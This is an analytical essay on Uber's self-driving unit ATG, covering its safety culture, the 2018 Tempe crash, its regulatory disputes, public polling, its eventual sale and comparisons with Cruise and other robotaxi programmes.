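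Meyhofer blamed reporters for looking for "sensational bits" and said ATG had scored 83 per cent for trust in a staff survey. A source told Business Insider that the 83 per cent was for commitment to safety. Meyhofer also said his teenage children had wanted to spend the last day of their Thanksgiving break at Uber, which he thought was strong evidence of a good culture. Khosrowshahi criticised Business Insider too, and did not accept that its article gave a true picture of ATG. But he told staff "We have screwed up" and said Uber was "radically changing" how it developed and tested the cars.

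That admission concerned development and testing. Business Insider's December article, based on accounts from ten current and former employees, made more serious allegations of fear and infighting. The employees described a unit in which loyalty to Meyhofer counted for more than qualifications. People who raised safety concerns or questioned decisions believed managers put them on a "hit list". One former employee said that speaking up about a risky idea put "a target on your back". So many staff thought the conference rooms were bugged that Uber had the rooms checked and told employees there were no bugs.

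A software developer described how this could affect the cars. To do the work he was hired for, he asked for data on what the car could not yet do. Colleagues told him it did not exist, and managers resisted collecting it. Someone then complained about him to human resources, and he believed Uber refused him a transfer and eventually pushed him out. Kelley, the operator who fell ill, lost his job in January 2018, and thought it was because he had raised too many safety concerns. Uber said he had let a car roll through a stop sign, did not report it, and later admitted this. Kelley denied that it happened.

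Unlike the evidence from the rest of Uber, these accounts describe fear inside ATG affecting what people would say about the cars. But most of the sources were anonymous, and some had lost their jobs. In a staff survey that October, 82 per cent of ATG employees felt able to report safety concerns without retaliation, 14 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent did not. The survey and the accounts are compatible. Four per cent of 1,100 employees is about 44 people, more than enough to include all of Business Insider's sources, and people who suspect their employer of listening in may not answer a company survey frankly. Staff may also have felt safer speaking up seven months after the crash than before it.

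### Whose culture it was

Nine months is a short time to change how more than 1,000 people work, so Kalanick's habits could well have persisted after he left. Business Insider's interviews also closely match Susan Fowler's account of Uber in 2016. In both, people who complained received criticism of their work that kept them from changing teams. Uber denied that any one manager could block a transfer. However, punishing people who complain is common in badly run companies, so the resemblance does not show that ATG learned it from Kalanick. ATG also kept two people in each car under Kalanick, who was in at least as much of a hurry as his successors, which weakens the explanation that the failings came from him.

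Khosrowshahi put ATG under a different kind of pressure. Kalanick thought Uber would disappear without self-driving cars, so ATG's managers did not need to persuade him that the unit should exist. Khosrowshahi had doubts, and half a dozen employees told Business Insider that Meyhofer wanted to show him impressive figures, such as miles driven. A sceptical chief executive can make a division safer by asking hard questions, but can also tempt its managers to focus on impressing him. But ATG started to remove the second operator only weeks after Khosrowshahi arrived, which was probably too soon for his doubts to explain the decision.

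Khosrowshahi's inattention is easier to establish. Employees said that he was too busy with Uber's other troubles to follow ATG closely before the crash. Thuan Pham, Uber's chief technology officer until 2020, said he periodically asked Khosrowshahi over two years whether ATG was making real progress, and urged him to ask the unit specific questions, according to passages quoted on Slashdot. Pham's criticism concerns the years after the crash, when Khosrowshahi had good reason to watch the unit more closely.

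ATG also had its own troubles under every manager. By March 2017 at least 19 employees had left since the purchase of Otto, and Fortune (2017) linked the unit's technical setbacks to internal struggles. More reports of infighting appeared in 2018 and in 2020, the latter in Efrati, *Infighting, 'Busywork,' Missed Warnings*. Kalanick had a part in starting the quarrels, since he had bought Otto and put Levandowski in charge, but they continued for three years after he resigned as chief executive.

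Conditions also differed within ATG. Operators in Tempe told Wired about good pay, free meals, regular debriefings and managers who trusted them. A supervisor there said nobody watched the drivers live because "we didn't want the operators thinking that we were just spying on them". This treatment was almost the opposite of what Fowler described at Uber, and it left Vasquez unsupervised. In Pittsburgh, operator Adam Caplinger reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light on his first day alone. Managers found from the video that he had kept typing after the car moved off, and fired him to set an example. The dismissal followed ATG's rules, but it also showed his colleagues that reporting themselves could get them fired.

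Most of the responsibility for the crash therefore lies with ATG's management. Meyhofer ran the unit when it removed the second operator, neglected to check the video and received Miller's warning. Kalanick had set up the race and refused to apply for a permit in California, which is reason enough to think he encouraged the haste. The evidence that he shaped the decisions of autumn 2017 is much weaker.

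### What ATG changed after the crash

Khosrowshahi and Meyhofer both stayed in their jobs, so the reforms also tested whether ATG could improve under the same leaders. In May 2018 Uber laid off about 300 people in Arizona and brought in Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, to advise on its safety culture, KQED reported. ATG carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one. The NTSB listed the results:

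| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Managers rarely reviewed the video | A camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and alerts a supervisor |
| Time in the driver's seat | Break required after 4.5 hours | Four hours a shift, with a break after two |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
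| ATG's response to an emergency | One-second pause, then hard braking only if it would prevent a collision | No pause, and hard braking even if it only softens the impact |
| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations, among other duties | Separate department under experienced safety managers |

With the higher limit on how fast braking could build up, the car needed 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4 to reach maximum braking, if that maximum stayed at 7 m/s². Had the car in Tempe started braking under this limit when it registered the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39. Driving more slowly helped even more. A car at 25 mph under the new limits could stop in about 11 metres, compared with about 42 metres for the Tempe car under the old ones.

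ATG reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms at 25 mph. That weakens its original case for the pause, though false alarms might be more common at 45 mph. The unit also gave every employee the right to report a concern and ask for testing to stop, which might have helped Miller in March 2018.

The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. ATG had moved its training and operational safety teams out of the operations department, so the people who assessed risks no longer reported to those who wanted more test miles. It had also started to build a safety management system, a set of formal procedures for finding and controlling risks and checking that the controls work. ATG expected to finish the system by 2024, and the NTSB said the plan "begins to address" the failings.

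### The return to the road

When the cars returned to Pittsburgh's streets on 20 December 2018, Business Insider's sources were unconvinced by the changes at ATG. They pointed out that most of the senior people from before the crash were still making the decisions. According to minutes of an internal meeting, Meyhofer's team was told "to demonstrate something very publicly in 2019", when Uber planned to go public. Meyhofer acknowledged "missteps" and said that the changes reflected the culture ATG wanted.

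ATG became more open about safety. It published its first safety report in November 2018, seven weeks before the cars returned. In July 2019 it published a framework for its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a car is safe enough for a particular use. On 28 August 2020 it filed an expanded safety report with the federal road-safety regulator and promised to make more information public. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, called this Uber's first major attempt to answer critics since the NTSB reached its conclusions.

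Neither document proves that the cars were safe. A safety case requires the developer to supply the evidence, and in July 2020 ATG had barely begun to work out how to test whether its car was ready to drive without a human backup. The driving record cannot settle the question either. ATG's cars covered more than three million miles before one of them killed somebody, and afterwards they drove far fewer miles at lower speeds. Even a poorly run programme might have avoided a serious accident with so little driving at those speeds.

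There is better evidence that ATG's procedures improved. The NTSB saw records showing that ATG now carried out its drug tests, and it recognised that the new cameras and the second operator addressed the specific failures behind the crash. The evidence that employees also became less afraid is much weaker. In September 2020 a manager emailed Khosrowshahi directly to warn him how badly the cars drove. That could mean that staff now felt free to speak, or that they still did not trust Meyhofer to listen.

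### Why a safer unit was still sold

If ATG's poor safety culture had been the main obstacle to its success, repairing it should have improved the unit's prospects. But two years after the cars returned to the road, Uber agreed to hand ATG over with its safety management system less than half finished.

Critics of Kalanick can reply that the reforms came too late. After the crash, ATG did no automated testing on public roads for nine months and lost its largest test site, and in the months that followed top engineers left for other companies. By August 2018 Uber's executives were divided over whether to find partners for ATG, sell it or keep it, ABC15 reported. The crash had thus helped revive doubts about keeping ATG before any reform could show results. But this argument holds only if the crash resulted from Kalanick's culture, and the dates make that harder to maintain.

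Another reply is that ATG repaired only part of its culture. The reforms changed how it tested the cars, but did little about promotion, infighting or managers' reluctance to hear what the software could not do. A unit with those habits could follow every safety rule and still build a poor car. What insiders said about ATG in 2020 fits this explanation better than it fits recklessness. But on this account the failings were mainly in Meyhofer's management and Khosrowshahi's failure to challenge it. Kalanick's part was buying Otto and the quarrels that followed.

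## What lost trust cost Uber

The claim that Kalanick's culture led to the sale depends heavily on lost trust, because that is the harm most likely to have outlasted ATG's safety reforms. Officials who lost trust in Uber could keep its cars off the roads, and the public could refuse to ride in them or press politicians to ban them. Officials acted against Uber in California in December 2016 and in Arizona in March 2018, while most of the evidence about the public comes from opinion polls.

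### The launch in San Francisco

Since 2014 California had required anyone testing an autonomous car on public roads to hold a $150 permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Uber had three months' warning that the rule applied to it, according to emails Hawkins obtained from the DMV for *Uber dismissed warnings about its illegal self-driving test for months, emails show*. On 16 September 2016 Uber told officials about its cars in San Francisco. Five days later, after Business Insider published video of one on Market Street, the DMV's lawyer Brian Soublet urged Anthony Levandowski, then head of ATG, to apply for a permit. Levandowski replied that a person had been driving the car in the video to collect mapping data, and that ATG did not intend to get a permit.

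The law covered vehicles with technology that could drive them without a person's "active physical control or monitoring". Levandowski argued that ATG's cars needed someone watching at all times, so they were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot. Soublet answered that the equipment made a car autonomous, whether or not anyone was watching it. Levandowski's reading had some basis in the wording, and a DMV official later told Hawkins that Uber's people had really believed it. But that reading would have exempted almost every test car in the state, because other companies' cars had drivers watching them too. Uber was also advertising its cars as self-driving.

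Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco on 14 December without telling the DMV. Soublet wrote to Levandowski the same day that the service was illegal and "must cease". Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016) printed the letter in full. Twenty companies already held permits, for 130 cars and more than 480 test drivers. Soublet explained that permit holders had to show that they could pay for damage and had trained their drivers, and had to report collisions and failures of the technology. He wrote that these rules helped to "build public trust".

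On launch day, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of the Volvos running a red light near the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, according to a local report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Residents also saw the cars turning right across bicycle lanes, Thadani reported. Two days later, Levandowski told reporters that Uber "respectfully" disagreed with the DMV and would keep going, according to Fortune (2016). The same day, Neri and Tigno (2016), two lawyers in the state attorney general's office, wrote to him threatening to seek a court order.

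On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. The DMV's director, Jean Shiomoto, offered Uber a dedicated team and her own help to speed up a permit, in a letter reprinted by the blog Etopia News (2016). Uber turned down the offer and shipped the cars to Arizona the next day.

### Who ran the red light

Uber blamed human error for running the red light and suspended the employee in the car. A spokeswoman said such mistakes were why the company believed in building self-driving Ubers.

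In February 2017 the New York Times reported, citing internal documents and two employees, that the car had been driving itself. Morris (2017) summarised the findings in *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*, including that ATG's mapping software was to blame. Axios (2017) reported that Uber then said its technology had "required human intervention" and that the operator "had time to intervene" but did not.

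Uber's first statement can be defended as literally true, because a vehicle operator is supposed to stop a test car that misses a red light. But most people took it to mean that a person had been driving, and the spokeswoman's remark makes sense only on that reading. The technology blogger John Gruber (2017) thought the wording was meant to mislead. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg fifteen months later, officials and journalists had good reason to be wary of Uber, which again had an operator it could blame.

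The San Francisco launch is the clearest example of ATG following Uber's habits while Kalanick was in charge. Uber launched first, then argued about the rules and left when it lost, much as it had in its ride business. The launch was less deceptive than Greyball, because Levandowski told the regulator that he would not apply for a permit.

### What the launch cost

Uber applied for a permit after all, and California granted it on 8 March 2017, 11 weeks after revoking the registrations (Fortune, 2017). The permit covered two cars and 48 backup drivers, and Uber had no immediate plans to carry passengers in the cars, according to KQED. ATG's weekly miles quadrupled between January and March, so the dispute did not reduce its testing overall.

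ATG lost most of its access to San Francisco's streets, which were among the most useful in the country for testing. If Kyle Vogt of Cruise was right that a car learns much more there than in the suburbs, moving 16 cars to the Phoenix area was a poor substitute, although ATG could still test in Pittsburgh.

The permit rules also required companies to publish how often their drivers took over, and Hawkins thought Uber had probably wanted to avoid this. When Uber later did report, it had the worst rate of any company that reported.

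### Arizona's welcome

Doug Ducey, Arizona's Republican governor, had promoted his state on social media while Uber was still arguing with California. *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016) reported that he welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads". The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed the lack of any "special permits or licensing" as part of the state's appeal. Ducey's 2015 executive order had created a committee to support self-driving companies while promoting public safety.

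Uber already had a close relationship with Ducey's staff. Emails his office released after the crash showed that Uber had begun testing on Arizona's roads in August 2016 without informing the public, according to CBS News. A spokesman for Ducey called any allegation of secret testing "100 percent false", and the Phoenix television station 12 News found that the Guardian's allegation rested largely on a single email from an Uber executive. But the emails show that ATG was in Arizona four months before California forced it out, so it might have expanded in Arizona even if it had bought California's $150 permit.

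Arizona's 2015 order required only that someone, inside a test car or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary. The state added no safety rules for test cars after a collision flipped one of ATG's Volvos in Tempe in March 2017. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before Herzberg's death, Ducey issued a new order. Companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the cars met certain conditions, but the state had no process for checking the statements. Companies with an operator in the car only had to obey existing law, so ATG, which used operators, sent no statement.

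### Whether better oversight would have saved Herzberg

The NTSB listed the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing among the factors that contributed to the crash. It compared the state's rules with those of California and Pennsylvania as they stood in late 2019:

| | California | Pennsylvania | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to test with an operator in the car | Compulsory | Voluntary, but all six developers had one | None |
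| Review by the state | Officials can ask for more documents | Officials asked all six developers for more information | None |
| Rules for operators | Special training and active monitoring | Training and a plan for tiredness and inattention; above 25 mph, a second operator or extra training | Ordinary traffic law |
| Testing with nobody in the car | Separate, stricter permit | Not allowed | Written statement that nobody checks |

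A permit system might have made ATG write down how it would keep operators attentive, which it had never properly done. But ATG held a California permit on the night of the crash and still sent operators out alone. Only Pennsylvania's rules dealt directly with a lone operator at 45 mph, and the state's officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced those rules. No state had such a rule in force for ATG when the crash happened.

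The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured which state rules work. It also criticised the federal road-safety regulator for letting companies choose whether to submit a safety report and for not evaluating the reports it received. Weak oversight left ATG's own managers as the only people checking its tests, and this became dangerous because they did so little checking.

### How officials responded to the crash

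ATG stopped testing in every city the day after the crash. A week later, on 26 March 2018, Ducey suspended its right to test in Arizona. In a letter to Khosrowshahi, he called the death "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Fortune, 2018). *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*, a news agency story in Lincoln Daily News, contrasted this with his celebrations in 2016.

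The suspension applied only to Uber. In late 2019 the NTSB pointed out that other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as ATG had on the night of the crash, because the state had not changed its rules. Ducey had evidently lost confidence in Uber rather than in self-driving cars generally.

Uber closed its Arizona operation on 23 May. Most of the people it dismissed were vehicle operators, according to CNN (2018). Meyhofer told staff that ATG would concentrate on Pittsburgh and San Francisco, and Uber said it wanted cars only in places where its engineers could work on them directly. The reason was sensible, but it was also convenient, because Arizona had banned the cars two months earlier.

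In California, Uber acted before officials did. Auto Rental News (2018) reported that Uber let its permit expire on 31 March 2018 and told the DMV that it would not renew it, so the company would have to apply for a new one.

Uber handled Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, worse than any other official after the crash. He had asked Uber to wait for the federal investigation to finish before restarting tests, to keep its cars to 25 mph whatever the posted limit, and to have its app alert human drivers when they were speeding. He then learned from social media that ATG planned to return that summer. "This is not the way to rebuild a constructive working relationship," he said (Aupperlee, 2018, *Uber aims to restart self-driving car tests in Pittsburgh this summer*). Kalanick had been gone for almost a year by then, so if this was an old habit, it continued under his successors.

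Uber did better that winter, when it applied for Pennsylvania's voluntary permit and received it before its cars returned in December. *Uber resumes testing of self-driving cars in Pittsburgh* (Aupperlee, 2018) reported that Peduto's office said it was satisfied. The NTSB did not finish its investigation until 11 months later. ATG sent out only a couple of cars, on weekdays, in daylight and good weather. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith was glad that Uber had asked for permission, since it had earlier suggested that it might not. But he thought professing "every confidence" in the team was the wrong attitude, according to Stanford CIS.

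California issued Uber a new testing permit in February 2020, three months after the NTSB condemned ATG's safety culture. By then 65 other transport companies had one (BBC, *Uber self-driving cars allowed back on California roads*). Uber resumed testing in San Francisco in March with two cars, in daylight only (Carey, 2020, *Uber resumes AV testing in San Francisco*). The pandemic soon interrupted road tests.

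### How much the officials' distrust cost

ATG lost its largest test site because officials distrusted it, but their distrust does not account for most of the lost time. ATG stopped testing on public roads before any government told it to, and stayed off them for nine months. At its 2018 rate of spending, nine months cost about $340 million, though the engineers kept working in simulation and on a test track. When it returned, ATG chose to limit itself to a one-mile loop and low speeds, in line with what Peduto had asked for.

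Losing Arizona could have mattered more later. ATG had hoped to win approval for a ride service there by the end of 2018, and Arizona would let a company run empty cars based on a written statement. Pennsylvania's law required a driver in the car, according to state officials who spoke to the NTSB. In 2020, ATG's leaders planned to put a car on Pittsburgh's streets with no human backup by the end of 2021, so the plan would have been illegal unless the state changed its law or gave the company an exemption. California offered driverless permits but set a high standard for them, and by late 2019 only Waymo had one.

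By the summer of 2020 ATG had a permit in California and approval in Pennsylvania, but its cars were nowhere near ready to drive alone. More trust from officials would therefore have helped it very little.

### What the polls measured

The best run of polls comes from AAA, the American motoring association, which regularly asks people whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle:

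| AAA poll | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Published March 2019 | 71% |

The first figure is from The Day's *Discomfort with self-driving cars ebbs in latest AAA survey*. The poll before the crash was taken in December 2017, according to Korosec's (2018) *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, and the one after it in April 2018. If AAA polled about 1,000 people each time, as national surveys commonly do, chance could explain a difference of about four points. It would not explain the ten-point rise in fear. The two-point fall by 2019 is too small to count as a recovery.

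Fear also fell by 15 points during 2017, the year of Fowler's post, Greyball, the Waymo lawsuit, the leaked figures on how badly ATG's cars drove, and Kalanick's resignation. If Uber's reputation had strongly influenced how people felt about self-driving cars, fear should have risen. Uber's conduct apparently did not make people more afraid of the technology until the fatal crash.

Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) linked the rise in fear to two deaths in March, Herzberg's and that of a driver whose Tesla was using Autopilot, which is a driver-assistance system and not a self-driving car. The April poll came after both deaths, so it cannot separate their effects. The December figure is also well below the other four. It may have been unusually low, in which case part of the rise was a return to normal. Even after the crash, people were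 less afraid than in early 2017.

Younger people changed their minds most. The share of millennials who were afraid rose from 49 to 64 per cent, MIT Technology Review reported. A robotaxi company would have hoped to attract this group first. Yet more than half of the drivers in the same survey wanted some automation in their next car.

People outside the cars had no choice about taking part in Uber's tests. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) also found that 63 per cent of adults would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle. Before the crash, 37 per cent of drivers had thought that sharing the road with such cars would make no difference to them, 13 per cent would have felt safer and 4 per cent were unsure, according to MediaPost's *63% Afraid To Ride In Self-Driving Vehicle, Down From 78%* (2018). That leaves 46 per cent who would have felt less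 safe. The gap between 46 and 63 per cent is only a hint that the crash alarmed pedestrians, because the earlier question was about drivers, who have a car for protection.

AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) concluded that trust in self-driving vehicles had not recovered a year after Herzberg's death.

None of these poll questions mentions Uber. They measure fear of self-driving cars in general, which Waymo also faced. If that fear had been enough to end a programme, it should have threatened Waymo's as well. The culture explanation depends on people distrusting Uber's cars more than other companies', and the polls don't measure that.

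### Whether distrust led to the sale

ATG had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, before the crash, so only Uber's ordinary ride business had customers who could leave in response. There is no sign that they did so in large numbers. Revenue from rides fell sharply only in 2020, because of the pandemic.

Public fear did not deter investors either. The group led by Toyota agreed to invest in ATG in April 2019, one month after AAA reported that 71 per cent of people were still afraid to ride in self-driving cars. The investment is weaker evidence of confidence because its terms protected the investors. But the service would eventually need passengers, so they must have expected the fear to fade.

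Distrust more plausibly led to the sale indirectly, with the crash causing ATG to lose time, its Arizona site and good engineers, and leaving Uber paying for a unit with little to show. However, goodwill from the public or the governor of Arizona would not have fixed the software problems of 2020.

Khosrowshahi also blamed ATG for keeping partners away, but those partners objected to ATG's existence, so even a perfect safety record would not have changed their minds.

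### Uber's past and its new robotaxis

Uber's opponents still use its self-driving record against it. In March 2026 Consumer Watchdog cited the San Francisco launch and Herzberg's death to argue that Uber could not be trusted with the robotaxis it is preparing with Lucid and Nuro. The group was campaigning against an Uber-backed California ballot measure that would limit what people injured in car accidents could recover and what their lawyers could earn. It argued that the measure would also protect companies with defective driving software. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, so no court ruled on their claim that ATG had wrongly disabled the car's emergency braking.

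The group made mistakes in its account of the history. It wrote that the DMV had filed suit to stop the 2016 launch, but the state's letters only threatened legal action. It also wrote that Uber went on testing "until 2018", which leaves out the two years of tests after the crash.

The group's evidence about the new cars is more useful. In California, Nuro's cars drove 157,561 miles in the 2025 reporting year with 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles. The year before, they had one every 2,044 miles. Waymo's cars averaged 19,234 miles between disengagements. These averages have the same weaknesses as the ones Uber reported in 2018, but a roughly 30-fold gap is a fair reason to ask questions. Smith, whom the group quoted, said in January that nobody outside Uber knew what safety standards, if any, it was following.

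California's officials were not persuaded that Uber's history should keep the cars off the road. Two months after the report, the DMV gave Nuro a permit to test the Lucid cars with nobody inside. This time Nuro, rather than Uber, had applied for the permit and was responsible for the software.

Passengers have shown little reluctance to book a robotaxi through Uber. Khosrowshahi told investors in 2025 that the Waymos on its app in Austin were busy. By early 2026 Waymo was giving 250,000 paid rides a week across all its services, according to Consumer Watchdog, and that November Uber reportedly added cars from Zoox, which Amazon owns, in Las Vegas. This evidence covers only people who took a ride. A car can be busy all day even if a large minority of customers refuse it, as long as enough others are waiting. The share of customers who turn down a robotaxi when the app offers one would be a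 better measure of trust.

The busy cars in Austin are also better evidence of trust in Waymo than in Uber, since passengers there use Uber to book a car that Waymo drives. Waymo seems confident that they will follow it to its own app. It plans to end the arrangement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta and launch that app in both cities in January 2028, Maxwell reported. The decision is a setback for Khosrowshahi's partnership strategy, but it need not reflect passengers' distrust of Uber, since Waymo already runs its own service in other cities.

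The Lucid cars will be a harder test, because Uber is paying for them, plans to offer them only on its own app and has put its name first on the project. Uber and its partners now plan at least 35,000 of the cars, up from 20,000, and Uber has invested a total of $500 million in Lucid, according to Maxwell. If one of the cars hurts somebody, many people will remember Tempe, even though Nuro wrote the software. Consumer Watchdog noted that Uber already declines, in its terms of service, to guarantee the safety of the other companies whose services it sells.

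## What happened at other self-driving companies

The start-up Zoox sold itself to Amazon in June 2020, Uber agreed to hand ATG to Aurora that December, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit in April 2021. Argo AI, Apple's car project and the robotaxi business of General Motors (GM) had all closed by the end of 2024. If self-driving programmes failed only because of bad company culture, companies with better reputations should mostly have kept theirs going. Cost and slow progress could explain the sale of ATG, with Kalanick playing little part, if they were also why those companies stopped.

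### Four companies without Uber's scandals

Lyft is the closest match to Uber. It was in the same business, lost more than half its revenue in the spring of 2020, and had built its brand on being the friendlier company. On 26 April 2021 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit, Level 5, to Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, for $550 million in cash, with $200 million up front and the rest over five years. Lyft said the sale would save $100 million a year and help it reach its first adjusted profit sooner. Khosrowshahi gave similar reasons for selling ATG. But Lyft's decision is not wholly independent evidence, because Uber's sale four and a half months earlier had removed the danger that Lyft's main rival would own the technology.

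Zoox was designing a robotaxi from scratch. Investors valued it at $3.2 billion in 2018, and Amazon reportedly paid a little over $1.2 billion for it two years later, after the pandemic had made it hard to raise money. This was a steeper fall than ATG's, whose price roughly halved. Zoox's board had also fired its founder and first chief executive, Tim Kentley-Klay, in 2018. Unlike ATG, Zoox kept working on the same car under its new owner, and it opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Its history suggests that a team short of money can survive if a wealthy buyer wants it, though Amazon waited five years for the public launch.

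Argo AI, in Pittsburgh, hired from the same pool of engineers as ATG, and Peter Rander, who had left ATG in 2016, was one of its founders. Ford and Volkswagen owned most of it, and Volkswagen's investment in 2020 valued it at more than $7 billion, about the same as investors' valuation of ATG the year before. Ford and Volkswagen closed it in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford said it did not see a path to profit for a number of years, according to Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

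Argo's closure counts against part of Khosrowshahi's explanation as well as the culture explanation. Argo closed even though it had the hardware and the partner that he said Uber lacked, since its owners knew how to build cars and it had put some cars on Lyft's app.

Apple, which Khosrowshahi named as one of the few companies that are great at both hardware and software, also gave up on building a car. It worked on the project for about ten years and reportedly spent more than $10 billion, four times what ATG spent, before telling roughly 2,000 staff in February 2024 that it was over. By then it had reportedly postponed the launch to 2028 and dropped its plan for a car that could drive itself everywhere. Apple had never announced the car and gave no public reason for ending the project. Its profit in its 2023 financial year was $97 billion, so it could have afforded to continue.

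None of the four programmes had a crash like the one in Tempe or a scandal like Greyball. Lyft and Zoox were short of money. Ford, Volkswagen and Apple had plenty, but decided the returns were too far off.

### Cruise's accident in San Francisco

The history of Cruise, GM's self-driving company, looks much more like Uber's. GM bought control in 2016 for $581 million, according to company filings cited by Michigan Public. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) gives the price as $1 billion. Cruise began a driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021, eight years after its founding, and was the first company to charge for such rides there. By autumn 2023 it had 950 automated cars.

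At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and published a redacted version of its report (Cruise, 2024). The car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately until they collided. Within a second of that collision, its classification of her became intermittent, much as ATG's software had kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. After the car hit her, its system wrongly judged that she had struck its side, so it pulled over to clear the traffic instead of staying where it was. A mapping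 error contributed, because the system did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent estimated that most drivers take about 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard, so few people could have stopped in time after she landed. But the Nissan had hit her in the next lane 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and a cautious driver might have braked on seeing that. Any attentive person would have known not to drive on after the collision.

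### What Cruise told officials

Cruise lost its permits largely because of what it did over the next few hours. After losing them, it hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, which interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. The firm found that at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October an engineering director told colleagues online that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise's staff met officials later that morning.

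At those meetings, Cruise's staff played a 45-second video and waited for questions, without mentioning the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the accident, and even after they had the full video, they let journalists see only a clip that ended before the dragging. Cruise gave a paralegal the main responsibility for its written reports to the federal road-safety regulator, and the first two omitted the dragging.

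The California DMV learned of it from another agency. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, hours after GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that "safety will be our gating factor", as Fortune (2024) reported. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave grounds that included misrepresenting safety information and operating cars that were not safe for the public. Cruise could still test with a person at the wheel, but it soon took its cars off the road everywhere and recalled all 950 of them.

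Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership", bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It told Cruise to change its culture, starting with the "tone at the top". But it found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead officials, and noted that Cruise had sent one agency the full video the same day.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving the federal regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This went further than the findings of its own lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, but both can be true because the charge concerned a written report and the firm was mostly discussing the meetings. Cruise and GM were paying Quinn Emanuel, and the firm did not interview any of the officials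 or examine whether the cars were safe.

Cruise's conduct resembles Uber's 2016 statement about the red light in San Francisco more than it resembles Tempe. In both cases, the company drew attention to a human's mistake and left out what its own car had done. Cruise lost its whole driverless business. Uber lost the registrations of 16 cars, but that was for refusing to get a permit, not for the statement.

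### Whether Cruise had Uber's culture

The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), quoted in Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise*, reported that insiders blamed Cruise's problems on a culture that put speed before safety. They said Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. In August 2023, California officials made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and remote workers were reportedly stepping in every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to Michigan Public (2023).

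Nobody accused GM of having Kalanick's values, and Quinn Emanuel noted that GM largely left Cruise to run itself. A founder in a hurry can apparently produce this kind of culture inside a cautious, century-old carmaker, so ATG could have developed its faults without getting them from Kalanick's Uber. But insiders gave these accounts of Cruise after the suspension, when they had a reason to look for someone to blame, and hindsight may have shaped them, as it may have shaped the accounts of Uber.

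### Why GM stopped paying

Cruise replaced its leaders faster than Uber had replaced ATG's. Vogt resigned in November 2023. Nine more people left in December, including senior lawyers and safety managers, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and created the post of chief safety officer. The new leaders said they were in no rush to return to the road, according to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024).

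On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move its engineers to driver assistance for GM's own cars. GM (2024) cited "the considerable time and resources" needed to expand, along with growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Michigan Public reported that Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and earned less than $500 million in revenue.

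Cruise's fines were small compared with its losses. California's utilities commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, fined the company $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records* put the federal penalties at $2 million. Cruise's adjusted loss was $1.7 billion in 2024, down from $2.7 billion in 2023, according to Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings*. At the 2024 rate, Cruise lost the equivalent of the combined fines about every 11 hours.

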